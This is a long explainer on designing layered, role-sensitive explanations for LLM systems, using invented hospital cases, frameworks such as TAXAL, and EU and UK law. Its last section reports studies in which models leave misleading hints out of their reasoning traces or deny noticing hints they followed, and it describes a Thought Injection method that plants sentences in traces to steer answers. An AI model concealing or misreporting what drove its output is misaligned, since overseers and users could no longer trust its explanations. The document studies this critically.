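# Designing layered explanations for different users of LLM systems, so that trust matches reliability

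## What an explanation should do for a user's trust

Large language models (LLMs) are AI systems that generate text, and people act on that text in medicine, law, education and private life. Many LLM systems also explain their output with a stated reason, a source or a level of confidence. A layered explanation divides this material into levels of detail, showing some immediately and the rest on request. Designers can also write different versions for readers with different roles, meaning their tasks and responsibilities in relation to the system. Both techniques are meant to help people trust a system about as much as its reliability warrants.

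Suppose a hospital's assistant reads a patient's record and writes: "Reduce metformin to 500 mg twice daily. eGFR is 38." Metformin is a diabetes drug, and eGFR is an estimate of kidney function from a blood test. This is almost enough for the doctor, who will also want the date of the test, the earlier values, the dosing guideline and some idea of how certain the recommendation is. The patient needs to know how many tablets to take tonight, why the dose has changed and when to call someone. An auditor reviewing the case six months later needs the model version, the data it received, the name of the person who approved the change, and a way to see whether similar patients get similar advice. Putting all of this in one text forces the patient to search through log entries for an instruction, but cutting it down for the patient leaves the doctor unable to check the dose and the auditor unable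 to reconstruct the decision.

*Triadic Fusion of Cognitive, Functional, and Causal Dimensions for Explainable LLMs* (Herrera-Poyatos, Peláez-González et al., 2025) proposes TAXAL, a framework for role-sensitive explanation. The framework divides the needs in much the same way but adds the developer, who wants to see what happened inside the model.

### Trust and reliance

Trust is an attitude, the extent to which a user expects the system to be right or helpful, while reliance is the behaviour of acting on its output. The distinction comes from research on autopilots and factory controls, which Lee and See reviewed in *Trust in automation*. They describe a chain from beliefs to attitudes to intentions to behaviour, in which other factors can intervene, so they write that trust "guides, but does not completely determine, reliance". For example, an operator may trust an automatic controller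 but have no time to switch it on.

LLM users often have reasons besides trust to rely on a system. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, point out that people do so to save time or reduce their workload. A doctor at the end of a long shift may accept the metformin advice without particularly trusting the assistant. A trust questionnaire is therefore weak evidence of what users will do.

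Overreliance means accepting output that is wrong, and underreliance means rejecting output that is right. The older literature calls them misuse and disuse, and Lee and See give an example of each. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty relied on a faulty navigation system for 24 hours, until the ship ran aground. Operators in some paper mills refused to use automated controllers and so lost much of their benefit.

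Calibrated trust is high where the system is reliable and low where it is not. A user's average level of trust is a poor guide to whether it is calibrated. In an invented example, an assistant answers 80 out of 100 questions correctly. Ana accepts all 100 answers. Ben accepts 80, which matches the assistant's accuracy, but the 20 he rejects are all correct, so he accepts all 20 wrong answers, just as Ana does.

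| User | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted (overreliance) | Right answers rejected (underreliance) | Wrong answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana, who accepts everything | 80 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Ben, who accepts the wrong 80 | 60 | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Someone who accepts 80 at random (on average) | 64 | 16 | 16 | 4 |
| A user who relies perfectly | 80 | 0 | 0 | 20 |

Ben would do better if he chose at random which answers to accept. Lee and See use "calibration" for the match between a person's trust and the system's capability, and on average Ben's is fine. He lacks what they call "resolution", which is how finely a person's trust separates higher from lower capability, and "specificity", which is how far it attaches to a particular function or moment. A doctor with specific trust might trust the assistant's dose arithmetic and doubt its reading of scanned letters. An explanation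 is worth including if it helps Ben tell the 20 bad answers from the 80 good ones. If it only makes him more willing to accept answers, he will end up like Ana, who gets more right answers than he does but catches none of the errors.

Explanations can lead people to follow a system's advice more often without making their decisions significantly more accurate. He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju (2025), in *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?*, asked 306 people to judge loan applications, first alone and then with advice from a system that was right 70% of the time. (XAI is short for explainable AI.) Some participants saw the advice with no explanation. Others could use a dashboard of charts, a scripted chat or a chat run by an LLM agent. With any of these explanations, people's final decisions agreed with the advice in 85% to 89% of cases, compared with 74% without one. Their accuracy did not change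 significantly and stayed between 62% and 67% in every group.

Explanations could do harm when a person started with the right answer and the system then advised the wrong one. People kept their own answer 57% of the time on average without an explanation, 29% with the dashboard and 11% with the LLM agent. Explanations could also help. People who started with a wrong answer took correct advice 60% of the time with one version of the scripted chat, compared with 35% without an explanation. People who used the LLM agent gave in to wrong advice most often, even though they tended to report slightly less trust than the other groups with explanations (the difference was not significant).

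### Faithfulness and plausibility

Faithfulness is how well an explanation reflects what produced the output, while plausibility is how convincing it seems to a reader. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argued that researchers kept confusing the two and that this is dangerous.

In the hospital example, the assistant gives reduced kidney function as its reason for the dose. The reason is medically correct, and the doctor finds it convincing. But the model may have produced the dose because an old note in the record contained the words "halve metformin". In that case, the explanation is plausible but unfaithful. This patient comes to no harm, but the next patient could be harmed if their record has no such note, because the doctor now expects the assistant to account for kidney function and it may not.

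Jacovi and Goldberg describe a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and an explanation that the judge takes to be the model's real reasoning. They think a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case in this situation. The judge can't detect the problem by reading carefully, because that would require already knowing how the model worked, and a judge who knew that would not need the explanation.

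They also describe a thought experiment in which a system highlights random meaningful words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would make better decisions with these highlights, because the nonsensical ones would make them distrust the wrong answers, yet the highlights would reveal nothing about how the model decides. Better decisions therefore don't prove that an explanation is faithful. A reliable warning signal of this kind might serve a patient well, but it would not serve an auditor, who has to establish why the system did what it did.

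Faithfulness is still difficult to measure. According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), researchers still rely on indirect tests that make different assumptions, and their results can vary by task and model.

The gap between the two properties matters more for LLMs than it did for earlier systems. Explanations of those systems were mostly charts, such as a bar chart of influential inputs or a saliency map, which shades the parts of an image that most influenced the prediction. A chart looks different from the prediction it accompanies, and the reader has to work to interpret it. An LLM gives the answer and the reason in the same fluent prose. Herrera (2025) points out in *Making Sense of the Unsensible* that an answer in ordinary language does not in itself explain the reasoning behind it. Ibrahim and colleagues warn that users mistake polish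 for reliability, since models state invented facts in the same confident tone as true ones.

In *Fool Me Once?*, Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024) had 85 doctors and medical students each judge 80 chest X-rays with AI advice that was right 70% of the time. The advice came alone, with a saliency map, with a written explanation, or with both. When the advice was wrong, participants were less accurate with text than with maps (by 6.2 percentage points) or with the combination (by 7.3 points). They still liked text best, and they rated the system with maps as 17% less accurate than the one with text, although the two were equally accurate. Text did help when the advice was right but the explanation was poor, because people agreed anyway. These differences cancelled out over all cases, so the text had mostly made people more likely to agree with the AI.

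Kayser and colleagues suspect that the assertive, human-like tone of written language leads people to over-rely on it. Prose may also be harder to check. Vasconcelos and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, found more overreliance with written explanations than with highlights, which take less effort to read. The X-ray results lend some support to this second account, since clinicians handled wrong advice better when they also had a map to compare with the same text. Both causes may well contribute. The written explanations in the X-ray study came from a model trained on sentences from radiology reports, so the size of the effect may differ for a current chatbot.

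A chat format does not necessarily do harm. In *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?*, Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues (2026) asked 42 people to predict bicycle rentals with help from a deliberately weakened model. Half could ask an LLM assistant about the model's charts, and the other half had fixed written guidance. The two groups performed similarly, and their combined average error was 99 rentals, compared with 121 for the model alone. All participants knew the model was imperfect and had practised on 16 cases with feedback, which may have mattered more than the form of the help. However, a pilot this small could easily miss a difference between the groups.

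### Fit with the reader, and control by the reader

Cognitive alignment is the fit between an explanation and the reader's knowledge, concepts and picture of how the system works. "Your kidneys are clearing this drug more slowly" fits most patients, while the eGFR value and its trend fit the doctor. A list of numerical weights for each word in the record fits neither. *Position* (2026), a paper on AI that mirrors human reasoning, uses the term in a stronger sense, for an AI whose reasoning matches the user's own. It argues that this can make people more willing to delegate decisions.

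That willingness is a benefit only where the system is reliable. An explanation in familiar terms can leave readers feeling that they have already checked the answer. In a related bias, the illusion of explanatory depth, people overestimate how well they understand something once they have an explanation of it. He and colleagues think this bias explains their results, although they inferred it and did not measure it directly. Participants with the LLM agent spent an average of 62 minutes on the study, compared with 34 for those with the dashboard, but had a significantly worse understanding of which features mattered to the system.

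Fitting an explanation to its users can also make it less faithful to the model. Springer and Whittaker (2018), in *Progressive Disclosure*, built a tool called the E-meter, which rated the mood of a piece of writing and could colour each word by its contribution. The model gave the word "I" a slightly negative weight. Several users took the colour for a mistake, although research links frequent use of "I" to low mood. Hiding that detail would have kept those users comfortable but left them misunderstanding the tool.

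User agency is the ability to understand, question, steer and overrule the system. For the doctor, this means being able to open the blood test, correct a wrong body weight, ask for a new suggestion and refuse it if necessary. For the patient, it may mean having a simple way to ask for a human review before the dose changes. Herrera treats agency as a moral matter, holding that an explanation should equip people to contest, amend or affirm decisions that affect them.

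Agency and trust conflict because people who trust a system put less effort into supervising it. The more the doctor trusts the assistant, the less often the doctor opens the blood test. Controls can also please users without giving them any power. Springer and Whittaker cite research in which people were more satisfied with a news feed after receiving controls that did nothing. In a study by He and colleagues, participants who could freely question the LLM agent resisted wrong advice least. Counting how often users correct or refuse an output when they should is probably more informative than counting the controls on the screen.

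### Where the two design ideas came from

Progressive disclosure, the technique of showing the essentials first and the detail on request, began in interface design. The Xerox Star, an early office computer, and word processors of the same period hid advanced controls so that beginners would make fewer errors. Springer and Whittaker applied the idea to explaining algorithms after two studies of the E-meter. In the first, they analysed responses from 74 people who tried one version with only an overall rating and another with coloured words. These people expected the coloured version to be more accurate, but after using both they split 37 to 37 on which they preferred. Nearly a quarter of those who chose the plain version believed that it considered the whole context, although both versions used the same model of individual words.

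The second study consisted of interviews with 12 students, half of whom saw the colours only after pressing a button labelled "How was this rating calculated?". One participant pressed it again, hoping for bullet points on why the system worked as it did. Based on this, Springer and Whittaker proposed giving explanations in stages. The user would first see the rating alone, then a one-sentence explanation, then the few most influential words, and finally further features and details of the data and the model. For a medical risk score, they suggested a short explanation, then charts of the main factors, then similar patients, and finally a tool for changing the inputs and seeing how the score changes.

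They left testing the full sequence for later work. They thought users might benefit from a simple opening view that hides possible errors, but the plain view was the one that led people to overrate the E-meter. If the aim is calibrated trust, any warning that should change the user's decision has to be in the first layer.

The audience-based definition comes from Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, a survey of about 400 publications. They started from the dictionary meaning of an explanation, the details or reasons someone gives to make something clear. Because the audience determines which details matter and whether the result is clear, they defined explainable AI as AI that, for a given audience, produces details or reasons to make its functioning clear or easy to understand. Even logistic regression, a simple statistical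 model that specialists regard as transparent, may need further explanation for other people. The survey also matches goals to audiences and lists fairness, for example, as mattering most to affected users and regulators.

Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues have adopted this definition for LLMs, as has Herrera. The definition requires clarity, but a patient can find an explanation clear and still take the wrong dose. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues themselves caution that a system is not explainable just because it inspires trust.

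The designer therefore starts by finding out who the readers are and what each of them has to decide. Before anyone drafts the explanation, the designer also establishes what it can truthfully be based on. The next steps are to divide the material into layers and create narrative templates that set the content, order, tone and cautions of the prose. The designer adds statements of confidence and known limits to this structure, and can then adapt it to the role and the person and add measures that keep users exercising their own judgement. The last step is to test whether people accept the right answers and reject the wrong ones.

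## Finding out who will read the explanation and what they need

A 61-year-old woman arrives at an emergency department with chest pain. An LLM assistant reads her record and writes: "Probable heart attack. Troponin 45 ng/L, ECG without ST elevation." Damaged heart muscle releases the protein troponin into the blood, and a healthy person's level on this test is below 14 ng/L. An ECG traces the heart's electrical activity, and an elevated ST segment would have suggested a fully blocked artery. The woman also has chronic kidney disease, which can keep troponin high for months without a heart attack. A second blood test in an hour should help distinguish the two, because troponin usually changes after a heart attack but stays fairly steady in kidney disease.

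This invented case also appears in later sections. Its three main readers are the patient, the cardiologist on duty, and an auditor who reviews the assistant's work six months later. Before drafting anything, the designer works out who will read the explanation, what each reader has to decide, what they will ask, how a wrong belief would harm them, and what they may lawfully see. This working checklist has not been tested as a method.

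### Questions to answer about each reader

The list of readers should include people who don't use the system themselves. A patient's daughter may read the explanation over the patient's shoulder, and the patient's family doctor may find it in the discharge letter. A cardiologist who has to pass the explanation on to the patient needs wording the patient will understand, as well as evidence to check.

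The designer then lists the decision each reader has to make, because a goal like "understanding the diagnosis" is too vague to design for. The cardiologist has to choose between treating a heart attack now and waiting an hour for the second test. The patient has to decide whether to have an angiogram, an X-ray of the heart's arteries that uses an injected dye. The auditor has to recommend whether the hospital should keep using the assistant for people with kidney disease.

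*Explainability in Context* (Bello, Bello and colleagues, 2025) offers a starting list of questions that readers might ask. Applied to this case, the list includes how the assistant reached its diagnosis, why it chose a heart attack, why it did not choose kidney disease, and what it would suggest if the second troponin were also 45. It also includes what the smallest change that would alter the suggestion is, and how far the values could move without altering it. A cardiologist might ask any of these. The patient is more likely to ask whether she is in danger, what the angiogram involves and which doctor has checked the computer's answer. None of her questions is on the list, because it covers only questions about the model.

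Designers have to collect questions from the readers themselves. Bello and colleagues suggest giving people example cases and asking them to write the explanations. A designer could give a few cardiologists ten old chest-pain cases, ask them to explain each in two sentences, and see which facts they put first.

Wrongly accepting the suggestion would expose the patient to blood-thinning drugs that can cause bleeding and a dye that may harm her kidneys, while wrongly rejecting it would leave a heart attack untreated. Comparing these harms helps the designer see which facts the cardiologist must not miss. The most important one here is the patient's kidney disease, which the assistant's message leaves out.

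Law and policy both determine what each reader may see. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues describe several hypothetical systems in which a full explanation causes problems. A chatbot that screens people for housing benefit might reveal sensitive criteria, a hiring tool might expose bias learned from its training data, and a content filter might show attackers how to get past it. Privacy law protects other people's records, and security can justify keeping a filter's details from the public, but an employer's fear of embarrassment is not in itself a legal ground for hiding bias from a rejected applicant. It helps to write down which rule forbids each disclosure.

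### TAXAL and its four audiences

TAXAL, a framework Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues published in September 2025, has three dimensions. The cognitive dimension is how well people understand an explanation. The functional dimension is how they use it, for instance to find errors, train staff or support a decision. The causal dimension is how faithful the explanation is. A plain-language reason mainly serves the cognitive dimension, while a counterfactual (what the system would have suggested if one fact had been different) mainly serves the causal one.

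A designer using TAXAL takes five steps:

1. Identify the reader's role.
2. Select the dimension that matters for the need at hand.
3. Choose a technique that suits that dimension.
4. Balance the three dimensions, since none is enough by itself.
5. Test the explanation where people will use it, and revise it with their feedback.

The framework distinguishes four audiences:

| Audience | Goals | What the explanation should offer |
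|---|---|---|
| Researcher, designer or developer | Debugging and better performance | The influence of individual words, and traces of activity inside the model |
| Owner, regulator or auditor | Compliance, fairness and legal auditability | Logs, counterfactuals and justifications that others can reproduce |
| Domain expert, such as a doctor | Decision support, safety and traceability | A clear rationale, causes and an indication of uncertainty |
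| End user, such as a patient | Informed consent, fairness and the ability to act | Simple, culturally accessible explanations in everyday words |

This is a useful first draft of a reader list, but it has gaps. Uncertainty appears only in the doctor's row, although a patient can hardly give informed consent to an angiogram without knowing that the diagnosis is uncertain. The second row combines owners with auditors, whose interests can conflict because an owner may want to defend a system that an auditor may have to criticize. The five steps go straight from the role to a type of explanation and leave out how much harm a wrong belief would do.

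Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues also propose four design patterns. Layered interfaces put a short reason on the surface and detailed traces underneath. Role routing selects the explanation's depth from the user's profile. Counterfactual modules let people try "what if" changes, such as a higher income on a benefits claim. Prompt templates build the three dimensions into the LLM's instructions.

In the main example, a patient has acute chest pain and a system suggests a heart attack. The cardiologist sees the raised troponin and abnormal ST segment, then the chain of findings that led to the diagnosis, then a counterfactual in which a normal ST segment lowers the probability of a heart attack. The patient reads, "Your test shows a pattern often linked to a heart attack", along with a recommendation for immediate treatment and an invitation to ask questions.

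Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues state that they simulated this scenario without real doctors or patients, so it illustrates the framework without testing it. Their other sample lines for patients, which appear under the heart example but concern asthma, suggest why testing matters. They include the claim that a blue inhaler reduces inflammation. Blue inhalers usually contain a reliever, which opens the airways but does not treat inflammation. A patient who believed the claim might see less reason to use the inhaler that does treat it. A doctor reviewing the text would probably have caught the mistake.

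Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues acknowledge that the framework's ratings of explanation techniques also rest on judgement. They rate each technique high, medium or low on each dimension, and none of their examples scores low on any of them. SHAP, a method that gives each input a share of the credit for a prediction, scores high on the causal dimension, but elsewhere in the paper they describe its causality as approximate and warn that it may not be faithful. The ratings are more useful for prompting discussion than for choosing a technique.

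### Other ways to divide the needs

Bello and colleagues arrange explanations in three levels. The first uses technical methods and knowledge of the field to explain how the model reached its output, mainly for developers and researchers. At the second, experts such as doctors and bankers question and refine that explanation. At the third, an LLM puts the result into ordinary language for end users and the wider public. The main difference from TAXAL is that each level draws on the one before. The explanation a patient reads has to come from the same evidence as the developer's chart, so a reviewer can check it against that evidence.

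Bello and colleagues illustrate the levels with a rejected loan application, using GPT-4 to write the explanations. In the first example, the applicant learns that a credit score of 580 "contributed -0.35 to the decision". This raw SHAP value would mean nothing to most applicants. When the applicant asks about a higher income, the system replies that at around $50,000 the income's contribution might rise to zero or above. It then offers to run a simulation, so the $50,000 figure appears to be a guess.

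The second example is more revealing because its model is a simple decision tree that anyone can check. It shows that a plain-language explanation can omit what the reader most needs even when the underlying model is fully transparent. The tree rejects every score below 600. At 600 or above, it approves anyone who earns more than $40,000 or has at least two years of employment. This applicant has worked for six years, so a score of 600 would be enough to get the loan. The LLM explains the rejection correctly, but when the applicant asks how to improve their chances, its answer offers only a "full evaluation" at 600 and general advice about paying bills on time. It leaves out the most useful fact, that the applicant already meets every other condition.

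Bello and colleagues describe their framework as a conceptual foundation that needs empirical validation, and warn that LLMs introduce problems with factual consistency. Francisco Herrera co-wrote both their paper and TAXAL, and both start from the audience-based definition of explainable AI, so their agreement about audiences is weaker support than it looks.

The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), started from the people whom a decision affects. It wrote *Explaining decisions made with AI* (2020) with The Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI, and drew on research with members of the public. Its chapter *What goes into an explanation?* distinguishes six types of explanation:

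- **Rationale:** the reasons for the decision.
- **Responsibility:** who built and runs the system, and whom to ask for a human review.
- **Data:** what information went into the decision, and where it came from.
- **Fairness:** what the organisation did to avoid bias, and whether it treated this person equitably.
- **Safety and performance:** how accurate and reliable the system is, and how the organisation tests it.
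- **Impact:** what the decision may mean for the person and for society.

These types cover the patient's questions much better than a list of questions about the model does. A responsibility explanation answers "Which doctor has checked this?", and an impact explanation answers "What happens now?" The ICO also distinguishes outcome-based explanations, which cover one decision, such as this woman's diagnosis, from process-based explanations, which cover how the hospital chose, tested and supervised the assistant. The auditor needs both, and is the only one of the three readers likely to spend much time on process.

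In *What are the contextual factors?*, the ICO names five things that affect which types of explanation people want: the domain, the impact of the decision, the kind of data, the urgency and the audience. It considers the domain perhaps the most important, so knowing who the reader is isn't enough. When a decision is urgent, the ICO advises putting explanations of impact and safety first. When it rests on medical data, some people may prefer to know what the result means for them and leave the reasoning to a doctor. An explanation for a woman with chest pain would therefore start with what will happen next, how reliable the suggestion is and who is checking it.

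If the assistant often mistakes kidney disease for a heart attack, an accurate statement of its performance should make this patient more cautious. Explanations should therefore not always aim to reassure, although the ICO writes that safety information lets people "be reassured" and Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues list reassurance among a patient's needs.

The guidance also predates today's LLM assistants, and its account of the rationale assumes that an organisation can trace how a model's variables and rules produced an output. The ICO describes it as good practice, not a statutory code, and placed it under review after the Data (Use and Access) Act became law in June 2025. As of July 2026, the ICO's list of planned technology guidance included no replacement.

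### Whether the role predicts the need

From the fact that someone is a patient, a designer can roughly infer what that person has to decide and is allowed to see, but much less about what they know. The woman with chest pain could be a retired cardiac nurse, and the cardiologist may never have used an LLM before. The ICO separates knowledge of the subject from technical knowledge. People who know the subject can follow a detailed rationale, while people with technical knowledge may want performance figures.

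Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues cite research by Wang and Ding in which less capable users became more willing to rely on a system simply because it gave an explanation, while more capable users responded to the quality of the reasoning. If that holds for LLM assistants, the readers who most need a simple version are also the least likely to notice that its reason is bad.

The same reader's needs can also change. In *Sometimes You Need Facts, and Sometimes a Hug*, Mathur, Zubatiy and colleagues (2026) interviewed 23 people aged 65 to 78 about an imaginary home robot. The participants were 11 couples and one woman who came alone. She and one partner in each couple had mild cognitive impairment. Participants saw storyboards of a routine reminder, such as a prompt to stretch, and of an emergency alert, such as smoke in the kitchen. For each, they rated four explanations that drew on different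 information: earlier conversations, sensors in the home, the person's recent activity, or the system's own confidence.

For routine reminders, the largest share of positive ratings went to explanations that recalled an earlier conversation, such as the person mentioning the day before that they felt sore. For emergencies, the largest share went to explanations that cited a sensor, such as a smoke detector that had just gone off. Participants wanted warmth and some detail from a system that might talk to them every day, and their preferences shifted with the risk involved. The same people judged both situations, so differences in role or knowledge can't explain the shift.

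Participants may have preferred sensor explanations in emergencies partly because those explanations were better supported. In the smoke example, only the sensor explanation gave direct evidence of a fire. The explanation based on conversation was that the person had left the stove on the week before, which is a poor reason to believe there is smoke now.

Confidence scores received the fewest positive ratings in both situations. But the whole explanation was a sentence such as "I'm about 95% confident that I detected smoke in the kitchen." The result suggests that a score is a poor substitute for a reason. It doesn't show whether people would like a score given together with a reason.

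Mathur and colleagues present the work as exploratory and draw no statistical conclusions. Participants did not use a working system, and the study measured what they found useful, not whether they made better decisions. Preference can be a bad guide to which explanations improve decisions, as it was for the clinicians in the X-ray study. Storyboards do give designers an easy way to learn what people need, since people can react to several explanations before anyone builds the system. Designers might also overlook the user's partner as a reader. Some couples saw the explanations as a way to learn about each other's day, which could be welcome or intrusive depending on the couple.

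Herrera proposes fitting explanations to the reader's expertise, the stakes of the decision, and how much the reader needs to contest the output rather than understand it. These factors are a better guide than the reader's role alone. A patient who has just received a diagnosis mostly needs to understand it, but if the same patient makes a complaint two months later, they need information they can use to challenge it.

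This evidence is thin, but it suggests that a reader's role predicts their decisions, duties and access rights reasonably well, and the vocabulary, depth and tone they need poorly. A designer can therefore write each entry in the needs table for a reader at a particular moment, and find out separately what that reader knows.

### What the law requires

The law requires some explanations. Under Article 15 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, people can ask an organisation what personal data it holds about them. If a machine alone made a decision with legal or similarly serious effects, they can also ask for meaningful information about the logic involved and the likely consequences.

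The Court of Justice of the European Union clarified this right in February 2025, in a case involving the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month after an automated credit check. The court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to their data. A complex formula would not be enough, but explaining how different data would have changed the result might be. If a company claims that the information is a trade secret, it must give it to a court or regulator, which decides how much the person may see.

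The words "actually applied" set a demanding standard for LLM systems. A plausible but unfaithful reason would not seem to meet it.

In the heart case, the cardiologist makes the decision, so the patient probably can't use this part of Article 15, although she can still ask for her data. The hospital's claim that its cardiologists make the decisions would be weaker if they approved every suggestion without checking it. Even when a person decides, the ICO advises organisations to consider explaining what the system recommended and how this informed the person's decision.

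UK law has moved away from the EU's. The Dun & Bradstreet ruling does not bind UK courts, and new UK rules on automated decisions took effect on 5 February 2026. *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* (Erskine-Fox) describes a shift from a general ban with narrow exceptions to a more permissive system with safeguards. The ICO (2026) consulted on draft guidance about the new rules until 29 May and planned to publish the final version in winter 2026. *ICO updates AI plans for 2026/27* (Linkomies) reports that the regulator also intends to write a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions.

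The EU's AI Act divides the work of explaining a high-risk system between the provider, the company behind it, and the deployer, in this case the hospital. Article 13 requires the provider to supply instructions that let the deployer interpret and use the system's output. Article 86 requires the deployer to give an affected person a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. It applies when the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

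Article 86 covers only the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring and education, except critical infrastructure. Medical devices come under a separate list, Annex I. If a diagnostic assistant counts as a medical device, patients would therefore have no right to an explanation under Article 86. That could change if the hospital also used the assistant to decide which patients see a doctor first, because Annex III includes emergency triage.

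In July 2026, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 postponed the main high-risk rules, including Article 13. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to Annex III systems and from 2 August 2028 to Annex I systems, which still include medical devices, as the law firm Reed Smith notes. The rules generally cover systems already in use by then only if their design changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

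The amendment did not postpone Article 86, which has formally applied since 2 August 2026. But the article may have little practical effect before December 2027, because the postponed sections include the rules for classifying systems as high-risk. A hospital that buys an assistant before the new dates would do well to require the Article 13 information in its contract, because it may be unable to explain the assistant without it.

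### The needs table for the heart diagnosis

The designer can now fill in a table covering each of the three readers at a particular moment. The GDPR narrows the auditor's access by limiting the use of personal data to what a task requires.

| | Patient, in the emergency department | Cardiologist, before the second blood test | Auditor, six months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision | Whether to agree to an angiogram | Whether to treat now or wait for the second troponin result | Whether the hospital should keep using the assistant for people with kidney disease |
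| Questions | Is this a heart attack? What happens next, and what are the risks? Which doctor has checked this? | Did the assistant take the kidney disease into account? What was her troponin before today? What else could explain the result? | What data did the assistant have? What did the cardiologist see and do? How often is it wrong about similar patients? |
| Cost of wrongly accepting the output | She has a procedure that she doesn't need, with a risk to her kidneys | The patient gets unnecessary drugs that can cause bleeding | The same error reaches later patients |
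| Cost of wrongly rejecting it | She refuses treatment for a real heart attack | Treatment starts late | The hospital loses a tool that may be catching heart attacks |
| What they may see | Her own record and an account of the assistant's part in her care | The record of a patient in their care, and the assistant's instructions and known limits | Logs, model versions and test results, plus the patient records that the review requires, without names where possible |
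| What to find out about the person | Her language, what she knows about her kidney disease, and how much she can take in while in pain | Experience with the assistant, and the time available | Clinical knowledge, and independence from the supplier |

For the auditor, accepting the output means accepting the assistant's general record, since the treatment of this patient ended months ago.

Designers will be able to correct most of these entries by talking with patients, doctors and auditors. The cardiologist's first question is harder to answer because the designer needs evidence that the assistant took the kidney disease into account, and the assistant can easily write that it did even if it didn't.

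## Choosing what the explanation can truthfully rest on

Suppose the assistant answers the cardiologist's question with "I took her chronic kidney disease into account, and the troponin still points to a heart attack." Part of this is a claim about the patient, which the cardiologist can check against the record, a guideline and the second blood test. The rest is a claim that the kidney disease influenced the assistant's suggestion, which medical knowledge doesn't help anyone check. A designer needs separate evidence for the two claims, and most of the available materials support only one of them.

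### Reasoning traces and summaries

Many current models write a reasoning trace before they answer. For this patient, the trace might list her symptoms, mention the kidney disease, discuss a second test and end with a diagnosis of heart attack. The hospital can log it easily, and it reads like a colleague thinking aloud.

A trace can influence the answer, because the model generates the answer from text that includes the trace. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (Hao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated this with a method called Thought Injection. The researchers asked three open models 50 questions that called for lists, such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century, and that almost always drew one particular item. Then they planted a sentence in the trace, worded as the model's own thought, that gave a reason to leave that item out. For Einstein, the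 mild version was that pseudoscientific groups had co-opted his name, and the extreme version was a declaration of hatred for humans. The item appeared in over 99% of answers without the planted sentence and in 7% to 44% with it, depending on the model and the version.

An instruction that blunt may have more effect than ordinary reasoning does. *Unreliable narrators* (2026), an article from the Canadian AI institute Amii, describes earlier experiments in which Lanham and colleagues deleted or altered parts of a model's trace before it answered. Accuracy fell sharply on difficult tests but hardly changed on easy ones, even when they deleted the whole trace.

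Written reasoning also leaves things out. In December 2025, for *Can We Trust AI Explanations?*, Mehta (2026) gave 11 leading models multiple-choice exam questions with hints pointing to a wrong answer and asked them to reason step by step. In the main experiment, one hint was a tag marking the wrong answer as verified, and the other was a remark that a user who is usually right believed it. The written reasoning mentioned the hint in 20.7% of the 1,908 trials with ordinary instructions. The rate was 2% for GPT-5.2 and 48.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

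Changing the instructions did not solve the problem. When Mehta told the models that researchers were monitoring their reasoning, the rate stayed about the same, at 21.8%. Telling them to look for hints and report them raised the rate to 100%, but they then also reported hints in 68.2% of 220 trials that contained none. In another experiment, this instruction cut accuracy from 43.6% to 27.7% and raised the share of answers that followed the misleading hint from 29.5% to 53.2%. A designer who adds "list everything that influenced you" to the prompt may therefore get false reports and worse answers.

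The 20.7% figure includes trials in which the model ignored the hint. Reasoning that leaves out a hint is not unfaithful if the hint had no effect on the answer. In one of Mehta's examples, Claude Sonnet 4.5 correctly expanded GDP as gross domestic product although a tag marked a different answer as verified. Its reasoning didn't mention the tag, which hadn't changed the answer.

Mehta also asked the models afterwards whether they had noticed any hints. They answered yes in 99.4% of the ordinary trials, and Mehta concludes that the omissions were deliberate. But the question mentioned hints and may have prompted a yes. The figure also conflicts with Mehta's count of 317 cases in which a model followed a hint and then denied noticing it, because the reported rates imply about 33 denials in total across the ordinary and monitored trials.

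In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) avoided the first difficulty by looking only at cases where the hint worked, which were 10,506 answers from 12 open-weight models. In 55.4% of them, the trace contained words related to the hint and the visible answer did not. Both contained such words in 32.4% of cases, and neither did in 11.8%. The trace-only share ranged from 19.6% for Qwen3.5-27B to 94.7% for Step-3.5-Flash. An auditor who received only the visible answers would miss much of what the traces disclose.

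Young counted keywords, including common words such as "source" and "pattern", which can turn up by chance in a trace thousands of words long. By Young's count, models acknowledged a professor's opinion more openly than any other hint. But *Lie to Me* (2026), a companion study that used an LLM to judge the same answers, found that models reported hints involving social pressure less faithfully than hints involving broken rules. A faithfulness percentage in a supplier's brochure therefore means little unless the supplier explains how it calculated the figure.

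Researchers also disagree about whether an omission makes a trace unfaithful. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that a short text can't list everything that influenced a very large computation, so many traces judged unfaithful for an omission are incomplete rather than false. They took traces that had failed the hint test, mainly from small models, and replaced each with three dots. In many settings this changed more than 20% of the answers, and in one setting 60%, so those traces had some influence on the answers.

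They also generated many traces for the same question. When the hint was a Stanford professor's opinion, one model mentioned it in at least one of 16 attempts almost 90% of the time. Extra attempts made little difference for hints in metadata or visual marks. The distinction between incomplete and unfaithful helps a developer decide whether traces are worth reading, but it is less useful to the cardiologist, who sees one trace and will be misled if it omits the decisive factor, whatever the reason.

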